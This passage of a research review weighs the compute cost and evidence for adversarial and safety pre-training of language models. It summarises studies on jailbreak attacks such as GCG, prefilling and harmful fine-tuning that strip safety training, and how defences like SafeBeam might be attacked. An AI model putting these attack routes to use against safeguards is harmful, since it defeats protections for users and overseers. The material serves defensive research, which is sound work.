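This experiment is also the most direct evidence against starting early, but its setup favoured late training. The model had only one kind of task to learn, the late attacks used that same task, and no further training followed that could have erased the robustness. A chat model learns from trillions of tokens of varied text, and its post-training covers only a small part of what an attacker might ask about. A fair test of early training would have to reproduce that mismatch. Researchers would pre-train models on varied text with and without attacks, give both the same late adversarial training, and then attack them on subjects which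 that late training left out.

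## What adversarial pre-training costs, and how little has been spent on it

A fair test of adversarial pre-training needs at least one pre-training run that includes attacks, and pre-training is already the most expensive part of making a language model. Jain and colleagues thought in 2023 that the expense would often rule it out, but they were considering token attacks, which need far more computation than embedding-space attacks.

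### Counting passes through the model

A forward pass runs text through the model to get its predictions, and a backward pass works back from the loss to the gradients. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe, Ian McKenzie and colleagues, mostly at FAR.AI, uses the usual estimates of about two arithmetic operations per weight and token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. An ordinary training step, which includes one of each, therefore takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone.

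An attack step takes only 2 units of compute, because its backward pass needs half the computation of a full one. A full backward pass computes gradients for both the activations and the weights, but an attack doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't need their gradients. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count the compute for image training this way in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The table applies the method to ALUM and to training with a ten-step attack like Elimadi's, both of which use clean and attacked text together.

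| Work in one training step | Ordinary | One attack step (ALUM) | Ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on clean text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding the attack | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Forward pass on attacked text | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| Multiple of an ordinary step | 1 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

Adversarial training with K attack steps takes (2K + 6)/3 times the compute of ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured 27 units of compute for their ten-step attack on images, and note that a more efficient program could save one unit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a higher figure for ten steps, 11 times the ordinary compute, because it counts each attack step as a full training step.

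All training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model before post-training took about 47 days. On the same machines, adversarial training with a one-step attack throughout would have taken about 125 days, and with a ten-step attack more than 400 days.

The measured time for ALUM is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues write that an adversarial step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary one, but their control implies a larger difference. They trained BERT for 1.6 million ordinary steps to match the time of 500,000 ordinary and 500,000 adversarial steps, which implies that each adversarial step took as long as 2.2 ordinary ones. Perhaps they meant "longer" literally, which would make an adversarial step 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one. Time can also rise less than the operation count because some work, such as updating the weights, happens once per step with or without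 an attack.

The difference affects how impressive ALUM's results are. If an adversarial step took only 1.5 times as long, the control had more training time than ALUM and still scored lower. If the count of 2.7 is right, ALUM used about 15% more computation than the control, which is probably too little to explain its higher scores on the hard tests.

### Attacks in real text

A GCG attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. At 200,000 evaluations, attacking one passage would use as much computation as ordinary training on about 67,000 passages of the same length. Nearly all of this computation goes into testing candidate strings. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which estimates the computation used by several attacks, found that changing the amount assumed for a backward pass altered the total for a GCG step by only about 1% for large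 models, because each step tests 128 candidates.

An R2D2 attack uses only about 2,570 evaluations, but one update of the weights took 1,568 seconds on a single processor, compared with 3.2 seconds for the embedding attack of Xhonneux and colleagues. R2D2's batch was four times as large, so R2D2 took about 120 times as long per example.

Attacking every pre-training passage the way R2D2 does would take about 860 times the usual compute. A developer could keep the total below twice the usual amount by attacking only one passage in a thousand. This would be practical if so few attacks on real text were enough to change the model.

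### Attacking only part of the text

If a developer applies adversarial attacks to a fraction q of the training text, and each step on that text takes m times as much compute as an ordinary step, the whole run takes 1 + q(m − 1) times as much compute as an ordinary run.

| Share of pre-training under attack | One attack step | Ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Half | 1.8 | 4.8 |
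| One tenth | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One hundredth | 1.02 | 1.08 |

Attacking the last tenth of batches takes the same computation as attacking every tenth batch, though the effect on the model may differ. Mid-training would be a natural place for the attacks. It made up about a ninth of the text for the largest K2 model, so a ten-step attack throughout mid-training would have slightly less than doubled the computation before post-training.

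Experiments on images suggest that the choice of which examples to leave out of adversarial training matters. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) reports that dropping 40% of the data at random cut running time by 30% and robustness by 7%. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes a more selective method, which tries a simple attack on every picture and then uses adversarial training only on the vulnerable ones. Training was 2 to 3.5 times faster, with comparable robustness. Image training usually goes through the same pictures many times, so testing them once saves more time than it takes. But a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, and the test would add a pass or two through the model for every piece of text.

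The same difference makes another shortcut less useful. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced a method that gets the attacker's gradient from the backward pass training already needs. The method builds up a strong attack by training on the same batch several times in a row, and it makes proportionally fewer passes through the data. With four repeats and the same computation, a language model would see only a quarter as much distinct text. Liu and colleagues knew of this method but chose instead to start ALUM's attacks halfway through training.

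AdvXL reduced the compute needed for its first stage partly by shrinking the images, and text has no obvious equivalent. A frog is still recognizable in a small picture, but removing three-quarters of a passage's words removes most of its meaning. AdvXL also saved compute by starting with a weak attack, which would carry over to text more easily. However, a weak attack risks catastrophic overfitting, which ruined Elimadi's one-step run.

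### What extra computation buys

Howe and colleagues ran the largest public study of how robustness in language models changes with computation. They used ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. In most experiments, they turned the models into classifiers, for example to recognise spam or to judge which of two conversations was less harmful. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so successful attacks are easy to count.

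Their adversarial training came after pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, mostly with GCG, and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool. They also strengthened the attack over time, from 8 search steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. This training took a tiny fraction of the computation used in pre-training. In one comparison, the fraction was 0.001%, which for Pythia equals ordinary training on about 3 million tokens. That much adversarial training cut an attack's success rate against the spam filter from 50% to less than 10%. The models also resisted GCG attacks that used twice as many search steps as the strongest attacks in training.

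Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total. They did, however, resist unfamiliar attacks better. After training on attacks at the end of the prompt, the large models resisted many attacks placed 90% of the way through it, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks placed at the start.

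Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time as the defender did more adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the attacker had the advantage, because when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that attacking could eventually take more computation than defending if this trend continues.

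In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier results from the project, Gleave (2024) said that defence needed orders of magnitude more computation than attack. But the defender's figure covers training that is done once and helps against every attacker, while the attacker's figure covers one attack on one input. The comparison also depends on GCG. Howe and colleagues note that attacks on a model's internal vectors are more efficient, so using them in training might favour the defender.

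Results from image classifiers are less encouraging about relying on more compute alone. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many classifiers on CIFAR10, and their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 90% for people. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that closing this gap with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors.

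The late training in Howe and colleagues' study hardened the spam filter with 0.001% of the computation used in pre-training. A ten-step attack on the last tenth of pre-training adds 77%, which is 77,000 times as much. A chat model has to resist far more than spam, so hardening it late takes more computation, as GPT-Red's training did. Still, anyone proposing adversarial pre-training has to show that it does more than the same computation would do in late training.

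### The price of a test

Researchers can test pre-training methods without paying to train a leading model. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026 that FAR.AI could train a near-replica of Nemotron Nano, a small open model from Nvidia, for about $100,000. He estimated that training a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model would cost about $2 million. That estimate assumes training stops when more text is no longer the best use of the computation, well before developers normally stop.

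Gleave's prices are for experiments on data filtering. Only the first row of the table comes from him, and the other rows are his prices multiplied by the factors worked out above.

| Pre-training run | Nemotron Nano | 120-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $100,000 | $2 million |
| One-step attack on the last half | $180,000 | $3.7 million |
| Ten-step attack on the last tenth | $180,000 | $3.5 million |
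| One-step attack throughout | $270,000 | $5.3 million |
| Ten-step attack throughout | $870,000 | $17 million |

A useful experiment also needs controls, which can share most of their training with the attacked model. Researchers could train one model normally for the first 90% of the run and then make three copies. One copy would finish normally, one would finish under a ten-step attack, and one would get extra ordinary training until it had used as much computation as the attacked copy. By the same arithmetic, the three together would cost about $270,000 at the smaller size and $5.5 million at the larger.

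The actual cost would be higher, because researchers would have to find settings that work. Elimadi tried six combinations of attack size and weight on GPT-2 Small, and only four passed the check for catastrophic overfitting. Each copy should then receive late adversarial training, which would also add to the cost.

### Who has paid for it so far

The published experiments on language models are small. Liu and colleagues trained BERT with ALUM for ten days on 16 processors and RoBERTa for seven days on 32, a total of about 9,200 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that would cost less than $30,000, not counting salaries and failed runs. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used more than 75 times as many processor-hours, on newer processors.

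Elimadi, an independent researcher, reports no hardware, price or funder. The nine main training runs, seven of them under attack, come to about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations by the method used above. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 20 times as much on a single classifier for CIFAR10's tiny photographs. Elimadi first tried to train from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens, but even the ordinary model barely beat chance on a test of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. Elimadi therefore started from the original GPT-2 Small, which gets almost every case right. A limited budget is thus part of the reason this work provides little evidence about attacks from the beginning of training.

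A search of public announcements found no grant specifically for the adversarial pre-training of language models, and no leading laboratory that reports spending on it. This is weak evidence that little has been spent, since funders often describe projects in a line and laboratories rarely publish costs by method. Much more money is available for safety research in general. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical work, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that organisation's funding commitments for 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, for projects such as monitors for scheming agents and automated tests of biosecurity risks. Any of these budgets would cover the smaller Nemotron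 experiment.

Gleave thinks developers neglect data filtering in pre-training because they don't want to disturb the stage that costs orders of magnitude more than any other. If a recipe works and they expect it to keep working at a larger scale, they change as little as possible. Companies that keep their models' weights private also have other ways to prevent misuse, so they don't ask the pre-training team to deal with it. Gleave considers it a mistake to overlook filtering. Developers are probably even more reluctant to try adversarial training, since filtering leaves the training procedure unchanged and adds little computation.

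Developers also have a practical reason to spend money on external filters instead. Gleave said that when someone finds a new jailbreak, retraining a filter is very cheap, while retraining the main model is slow and expensive. But filters add computation to every conversation, whereas an adversarially trained model costs no more to run than an ordinary one, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out. For a model with many users, a large one-off training cost could in principle pay for itself, but only if the model became robust enough for the developer to remove some filters.

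Gleave expects developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to be the first to adopt safety measures in pre-training, because they have fewer alternatives. A filter on a company's servers can't protect a copy that runs on someone else's computer. But the person running that copy can fine-tune it, which may remove the robustness gained in pre-training.

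## Safety material in the pre-training data, and when to add it, 2023 to 2026

Safety pre-training changes the training text but doesn't attack the model. Researchers have tested it more than any other early intervention. The results matter for adversarial pre-training because both approaches address the concern that safety training added late is shallow. If better text fixes this, attacks during pre-training have less to add.

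### Labels for good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on 3.3 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from producing offensive text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text. For offensive text, the scorer was a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic.

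The team compared five ways of using these ratings, and conditional training worked best overall. This method kept all the text but put a marker before each sentence to label it good or bad, so the model learned to predict both kinds and to tell them apart. The team then prompted the finished model with the "good" marker to generate text. The average toxicity of its output was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training. The model roughly matched the ordinary one on language tests but was worse at writing working code.

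Korbak and colleagues then tested the models with adversarially chosen prompts. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, played the attacker for ten rounds. For offensive text, each round went like this:

1. Measure how toxic the model's replies are to each prompt in a pool. People wrote the first prompts.
2. Draw four prompts at random, favouring those that got the worst replies.
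3. Show the four to InstructGPT as examples, ask it for 20 more of the same kind, and add these to the pool.

The attack therefore adapted to each model. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on offensive text and personal information. But their replies got worse each round without levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would probably have got further. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each word in a bad sentence, gave the most robust model for offensive text but the least robust for personal information. The attacks were used only in testing, so none of the models learned from them.

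The team also tested switching ordinary models to conditional training halfway or nine-tenths of the way through pre-training. Neither switch worked as well as using labels from the start. For personal information, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for labels in the last half and 0.0023 for labels in the last tenth (lower is better). It also took ten rounds of attack to become as leaky as a late-trained model was after one. But it had learned from two or ten times as much labelled text, so this experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more safety data.

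### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a more elaborate treatment to a model of 1.7 billion parameters, which they released as SafeLM. They prepared its training text as follows:

1. Rate each document for harm, from 0 for harmless to 5. A GPT-4 model rated 10,000 examples, and a small classifier learned from them. A larger language model gave a second rating, and the team used the higher of the two.
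2. Keep the documents rated 0 as they are.
3. Rewrite the documents rated 1 to 3 so that they explain the harm in them. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. This produced over 100 billion tokens.
4. Turn the documents rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. Then turn those dialogues into educational articles about the moral questions they raise.
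5. Insert a special tag at random places in harmful passages, at 5% of the token positions.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the tag when the finished model generates text. It keeps several possible continuations at once. At each step, it discards the half with the highest probability of being followed by the tag and picks the most natural of the rest.

After instruction tuning that included refusals, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

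| Pre-training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Documents rated 0 and rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags, with SafeBeam decoding | 8.4% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The last row changes both the data and the decoding, so better training text alone does not explain the fall from 20.0% to 8.4%. The tags needed to be in the pre-training data. When the team added them only in instruction tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

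The term "attack success rate" overstates what these figures measure, because the tests used ready-made harmful requests from four public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and did not search for prompts that would defeat this particular model. The results are good evidence that safety pre-training helps refusals survive later training, but much weaker evidence that it helps against jailbreaks.

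### Should harmful text stay in?

Filtering makes more sense when the danger lies in knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two keywords from a list. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all the flagged documents, more than 8% of the total.

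To measure what the models knew, the team asked them questions about harmless facts related to the dangerous ones. They compared filtering with two late defences, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. The study is a rare comparison between an early change to the data and late adversarial training.

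Neither approach was clearly better against attacks through the prompt. Filtering resisted GCG better on average, while the late defences did better when the prompt contained 16 worked examples of questions and answers. Results were also mixed against attacks on the model's internal vectors. But filtering was much more resistant to fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biological text, lasting more than ten times as long as the late defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

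Filtering may remove a model's dangerous knowledge without making it refuse harmful requests. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. Filtering also does little against prompt injection, because following an injected instruction, such as one to forward a user's messages to a stranger, may take no dangerous knowledge.

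Offensive language is a different problem, because a model hardly needs special knowledge to insult someone. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

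More 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. The main treatment was steering, which finds the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it as the model writes. With weak steering, the model trained without 4chan text scored 36.3 out of 100 for toxicity on one set of prompts, and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 16.3. Shares above 10% gave worse results. The 4chan text also helped when the team trained the models on pairs of answers to favour the better one, where toxicity was 27.5 with it and 38.9 without it, but it barely helped with ordinary fine-tuning.

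The proposed explanation is superposition, the overlap between features inside a network. Kenneth Li and colleagues measure how entangled a feature is by its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert v_i^{\top}v_j\rvert$$

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The team trained tiny transformers that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, so the largest overlap had to be at least 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more than the others, and the gap closed as the team added examples of them. If toxicity is rare in a language model's training text, its direction may therefore overlap heavily with those of unrelated features, and steering away from toxicity would disturb them too.

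The same models were also tested against GCG on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the one trained on 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That difference is 15 requests, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. This is weak evidence that toxic data helps against jailbreaks, and the result for toxicity is much stronger.

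The filtering studies are compatible with each other. Keeping a recipe out of the data can work because a model is unlikely to reinvent it. A general type of behaviour, such as abuse or fraud, is much harder to keep out, and a model needs to recognise it in order to refuse it.

### A controlled test of timing

Most of this work included the safety material from the first training step. In January 2026, Sam and colleagues published the first systematic test of when to introduce it. Several of them had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, and they used the data from that paper. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding the safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all.

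Each model learned only from text rated safe until the safety material was added. The control model, which never received that material, was therefore trained entirely on safe text rather than on ordinary web text. This is a sensible control for testing timing, but it may exaggerate the benefit of the safety material, since Maini and colleagues had found that safe text alone gave worse results than unfiltered text.

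Sam and colleagues tested each model straight after pre-training, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K. In the first test, they gave the model the beginning of a harmful text and measured how often it continued it. In the other two, they used ready-made harmful requests. They also ran GCG separately against each model. The table gives the starting points with the lowest attack success rates. Ordinary decoding here means picking each token at random from the ten most probable.

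| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam decoding |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, a short delay in adding the safety material helped. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge first, and that it may learn only shallow rules from safety material added too early. The model trained without the material was the least safe straight after pre-training. The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, when starting at 60% no longer worked as well as starting at 20%.

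SafeBeam gave a different result because it depends on the tag. The longer a model trains with tags, the better it can learn which text they belong to. Sam and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the models' internal activations. The classifier did best on models trained with tags from the beginning.

The GCG result matters most for adversarial pre-training. Under ordinary decoding, resistance to GCG didn't differ noticeably whether safety material was added from the start, from 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training, or never, so the material apparently gave little protection by itself. Under SafeBeam, models that got the material from 20% or 60% were much more robust than those that got it from the start or never. SafeBeam works rather like a filter on the model's output, and GCG normally doesn't try to get past such filters.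 An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could also search for suffixes that keep the tag's probability low.

An earlier start also meant more safety data. The model that began at 0% had the modified text for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that more of the material did not consistently make models safer. That holds for ordinary decoding, where the model that started at 20% beat one with more safety data, but not for the first three SafeBeam tests, where the model with the most safety data did best. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same amount of safety text and change only when it appears in training.

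The safety material did not reduce general ability, as this table of accuracy on standard tests shows.

| Test | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.9 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.7 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 42.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.6 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
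| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 12.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 58.8 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Average | 37.2 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

The higher average for an early start comes entirely from TriviaQA and GSM8K. A likely reason for the TriviaQA result is that the rewritten documents preserve facts that a safe-only corpus leaves out. The CommonsenseQA scores are almost uninformative, because guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%. Models with an early start answered slightly more harmless requests under ordinary decoding but refused slightly more of them under SafeBeam.

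This suggests that adversarial pre-training may not need attacks from the first step. In ALUM, the attacks began halfway through, and nobody has compared that with other starting points. But the best time to add attacks may differ from the best time to add text about safety, because attacks make the prediction task harder.

### Training a model to check what it writes

Some methods from 2026 do more than select the training text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning during pre-training at Meta. The model under training wrote continuations of unsafe passages, and a stronger model rewarded the safer ones. In continual pre-training of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this improved safety on other unsafe passages by 18.5% relative to ordinary training. The method is closer to adversarial training than a fixed corpus is, because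 it responds to what the current model writes, but it doesn't search for passages that make the model fail.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained a model to judge its own text as it writes. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each training document into segments of about 100 words, uses a small classifier to judge each segment "safe" or "unsafe", and inserts the verdict right after the segment. An unsafe verdict also includes the type of harm, and the document ends there. The model learns to predict these verdicts along with the rest of the text. In fine-tuning, a similar verdict on the user's request comes before the answer, and another follows each part of the answer.

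Regular verdicts should help against prefilling, an attack that starts the model's reply with words such as "Sure, here is how". Prefilling exploits the shallowness of late safety training, but a model trained with reflections has to give another verdict soon afterwards, and it stops if that verdict is "unsafe".

Jinhan Li and colleagues argue that safe data can't solve this problem, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They showed this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Saying that a particular drug causes heart failure counted as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but telling someone which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. The team removed every harmful example from a small model's training text, but prefilling still produced a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, because the model had learned to reverse the facts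 it knew. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought this close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With reflections, prefilling succeeded 7.6% of the time and accuracy was 75.0%.

They then trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text and tested it with plain harmful requests, prefilling, GCG and two kinds of fine-tuning. The model resisted prefilling and GCG better than an ordinary model and SafeLM, both of which remained easy to attack. This tested SafeLM more severely than the ready-made requests Maini and colleagues used. The result fits Sam and colleagues' finding that safety text gives little protection against GCG under ordinary decoding.

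For another comparison, the team trained a second model that learned to write verdicts only in post-training. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model that had also seen verdicts in pre-training, though the latter raised slightly more false alarms. The late-trained model was also more likely to stop giving verdicts under attack. The gap in recognising unsafe answers narrowed as the models grew, up to 4 billion parameters, so early training may matter less for large models. The early-trained model also had far more practice at writing verdicts, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity either.

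Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate above 75% for SafeLM and the ordinary model, but only to 7% for the model with reflections. The 7% result depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning. The team mixed about 30 examples from the model's earlier instruction tuning, with their verdicts, into the attacker's data, and added a token to the prompt that made the model start with a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate was 79.5%. The method may protect a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but it doesn't protect a model that anyone can download and retrain.

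GCG and prefilling are also general-purpose attacks. An attack designed for this defence, like those of Nasr and colleagues, would probably target the model's verdict on its own text. Jinhan Li and colleagues tried a simple version in their artificial world by writing "safe" at the start of the reply. It would be a harder test to search for prompts that make the larger model misjudge what it has written.

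### Safety in mid-training

A developer can avoid a new pre-training run by adding safety material to a finished base model. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, did this in October 2026 with about 200 million tokens, far less than the 100 billion that Maini and colleagues had generated. They wanted the model to learn safety as part of reasoning in general. For each of 185,000 prompts, some harmful and most of them harmless, the process went like this:

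1. Give the base model the prompt, a label that marks it safe or unsafe, and a reference answer. If the prompt is a known jailbreak, a note may also name the trick it uses.
2. Ask the model to write a short document under fixed headings, which cover the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond.
3. Ask it to write out its reasoning and an answer based on that document.
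4. Have another model check the result, and try again if it fails.
5. Train the base model on the accepted documents and answers with ordinary next-token prediction.

A mathematics problem and a request to steal passwords go through the same steps. For the password request, the consequences include loss of privacy, and the best response is to explain how to recover one's own account.

Attack success rates were 72% to 81% lower than for Alibaba's original open Qwen3 base models. They fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 34.1% to 6.6% at 4 billion, and from 25.4% to 4.9% at 8 billion. The tests used plain harmful requests and ready-made jailbreak prompts from seven public collections, with no search for new attacks against these models.

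The comparison with base models makes the method look better than it is. A base model hasn't yet learned to answer as an assistant, and part of the new training material consisted of prompts and answers in chat format. Scores on general tests also rose sharply, from 47.6 to 73.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the training taught the model both to answer questions and to answer them safely. A fairer comparison is between models that have both had the same kind of instruction tuning, with equal amounts of safety and general data. In that comparison, safety mid-training still lowered the rates substantially, from 17.2% to 8.9% for the smallest model, from 10.8% to 5.5% for the middle one, and from 12.6% to 3.4% for the largest.

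The benefit also persisted through later training. When instruction tuning contained no safety examples, the middle model's rate was 7.6%, compared with 13.6% without safety mid-training. A version that instead received 2.7 billion tokens of the *Safety Pretraining* data in mid-training had a rate of 17.3%. When reinforcement learning used only general tasks, the middle model's safety was 1.4 points lower than when safety tasks were included, and the untreated model's was 13.2 points lower.

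Zhao and colleagues also used one set of reasoning data at two stages. The 4-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 22.8% when the data was used for fine-tuning and 7.5% when it was used for mid-training. This comes closer than most comparisons to a test of timing, because both models learned from the same examples. But the training method also differed, since mid-training taught the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers. Late training also did better than 22.8% in the main comparison, where fine-tuning the untreated model on about 10,000 examples of its own reasoning gave a rate of 10.8%.

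### Passing safety on to other models

If safety pre-training has to start early, a developer with a finished model has missed the chance. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to get around this by using SafeLM as a teacher for models that had already finished ordinary pre-training. The student writes its own response to a prompt taken from the safety pre-training data. At each token, the teacher calculates which tokens it would have considered likely at that point, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. The loss for one token is

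$$\sum_{v}p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where p(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v and q(v) is the teacher's. The loss is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose that the student gives 40% to a word that begins a harmful instruction, and the teacher gives it 1%. That word adds about 1.5 to the loss. In the reverse case, with 1% from the student and 40% from the teacher, it contributes almost nothing. The method therefore mainly corrects the student's own bad tendencies. A second loss, on ordinary instruction data, preserves the student's general ability.

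The first student was SmolLM2, a model with the same design and size as SafeLM but ordinary pre-training. The tests used the same four collections of harmful requests as Maini and colleagues, and were run before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. With ordinary safety post-training, SmolLM2's attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 14.2% after this fine-tuning. With SafeLM as teacher, it rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. SafeLM's own rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

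Both parts of the method were necessary. When the student learned from responses written by SafeLM, the rate after fine-tuning was 15.5%. When the student wrote its own responses but learned from a teacher with only late safety training, the rate was 15.8%. Teaching worked less well for larger students from a different family. Llama 3 8B ended at 11.9%, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training.

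SafeLM averaged 27.4 on general tests, compared with 48.0 for SmolLM2. The gap is more likely due to the amount of training data than to safety pre-training, which Shang and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. SmolLM2's developers trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, many times more than SafeLM had. Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model trained in the same way on ordinary text and found similar general ability. All four of Sam and colleagues' models also scored below 8% on GSM8K, including the one with no added safety material.

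Distillation complicates the argument for starting early. The student models had already finished ordinary pre-training, yet they gained some of the durability that late safety training usually lacks. A model can therefore gain some durability without safety material in its own pre-training, although the teacher's pre-training did contain it. Distillation also made the removal of knowledge more durable. Shang and colleagues used a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* to teach another model to forget facts related to biological weapons. After mathematics training, the student's accuracy on questions about those facts rose by less than one point, compared with about eight points for a model that had undergone an ordinary late method of knowledge removal.

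The protection was weaker against deliberate tampering. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on 500 other harmful questions. With 10% harmful data, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the SmolLM2 student and 57.4% against the version with ordinary safety training. With 20% or more, these two models were about equally vulnerable, while attacks on SafeLM succeeded 23.2% of the time at 20%.

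## Attacks during next-word training, 2026

In September 2026, Elimadi published the closest test so far of adversarial pre-training on a GPT-style model. Earlier experiments had attacked recurrent networks, encoders such as BERT, or transformers that worked on lists of numbers. Elimadi attacked GPT-2 Small while it learned to predict ordinary web text. Elimadi wanted to find out whether adversarial training makes a model's inner workings easier to trace, so the experiment included no jailbreaks or prompt injections. The measurements still give some idea of how attacks during pre-training affect a language model.

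### A billion more tokens under attack

Elimadi started from OpenAI's finished GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and trained seven copies on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy trained normally. The other six minimised a mixture of two losses:

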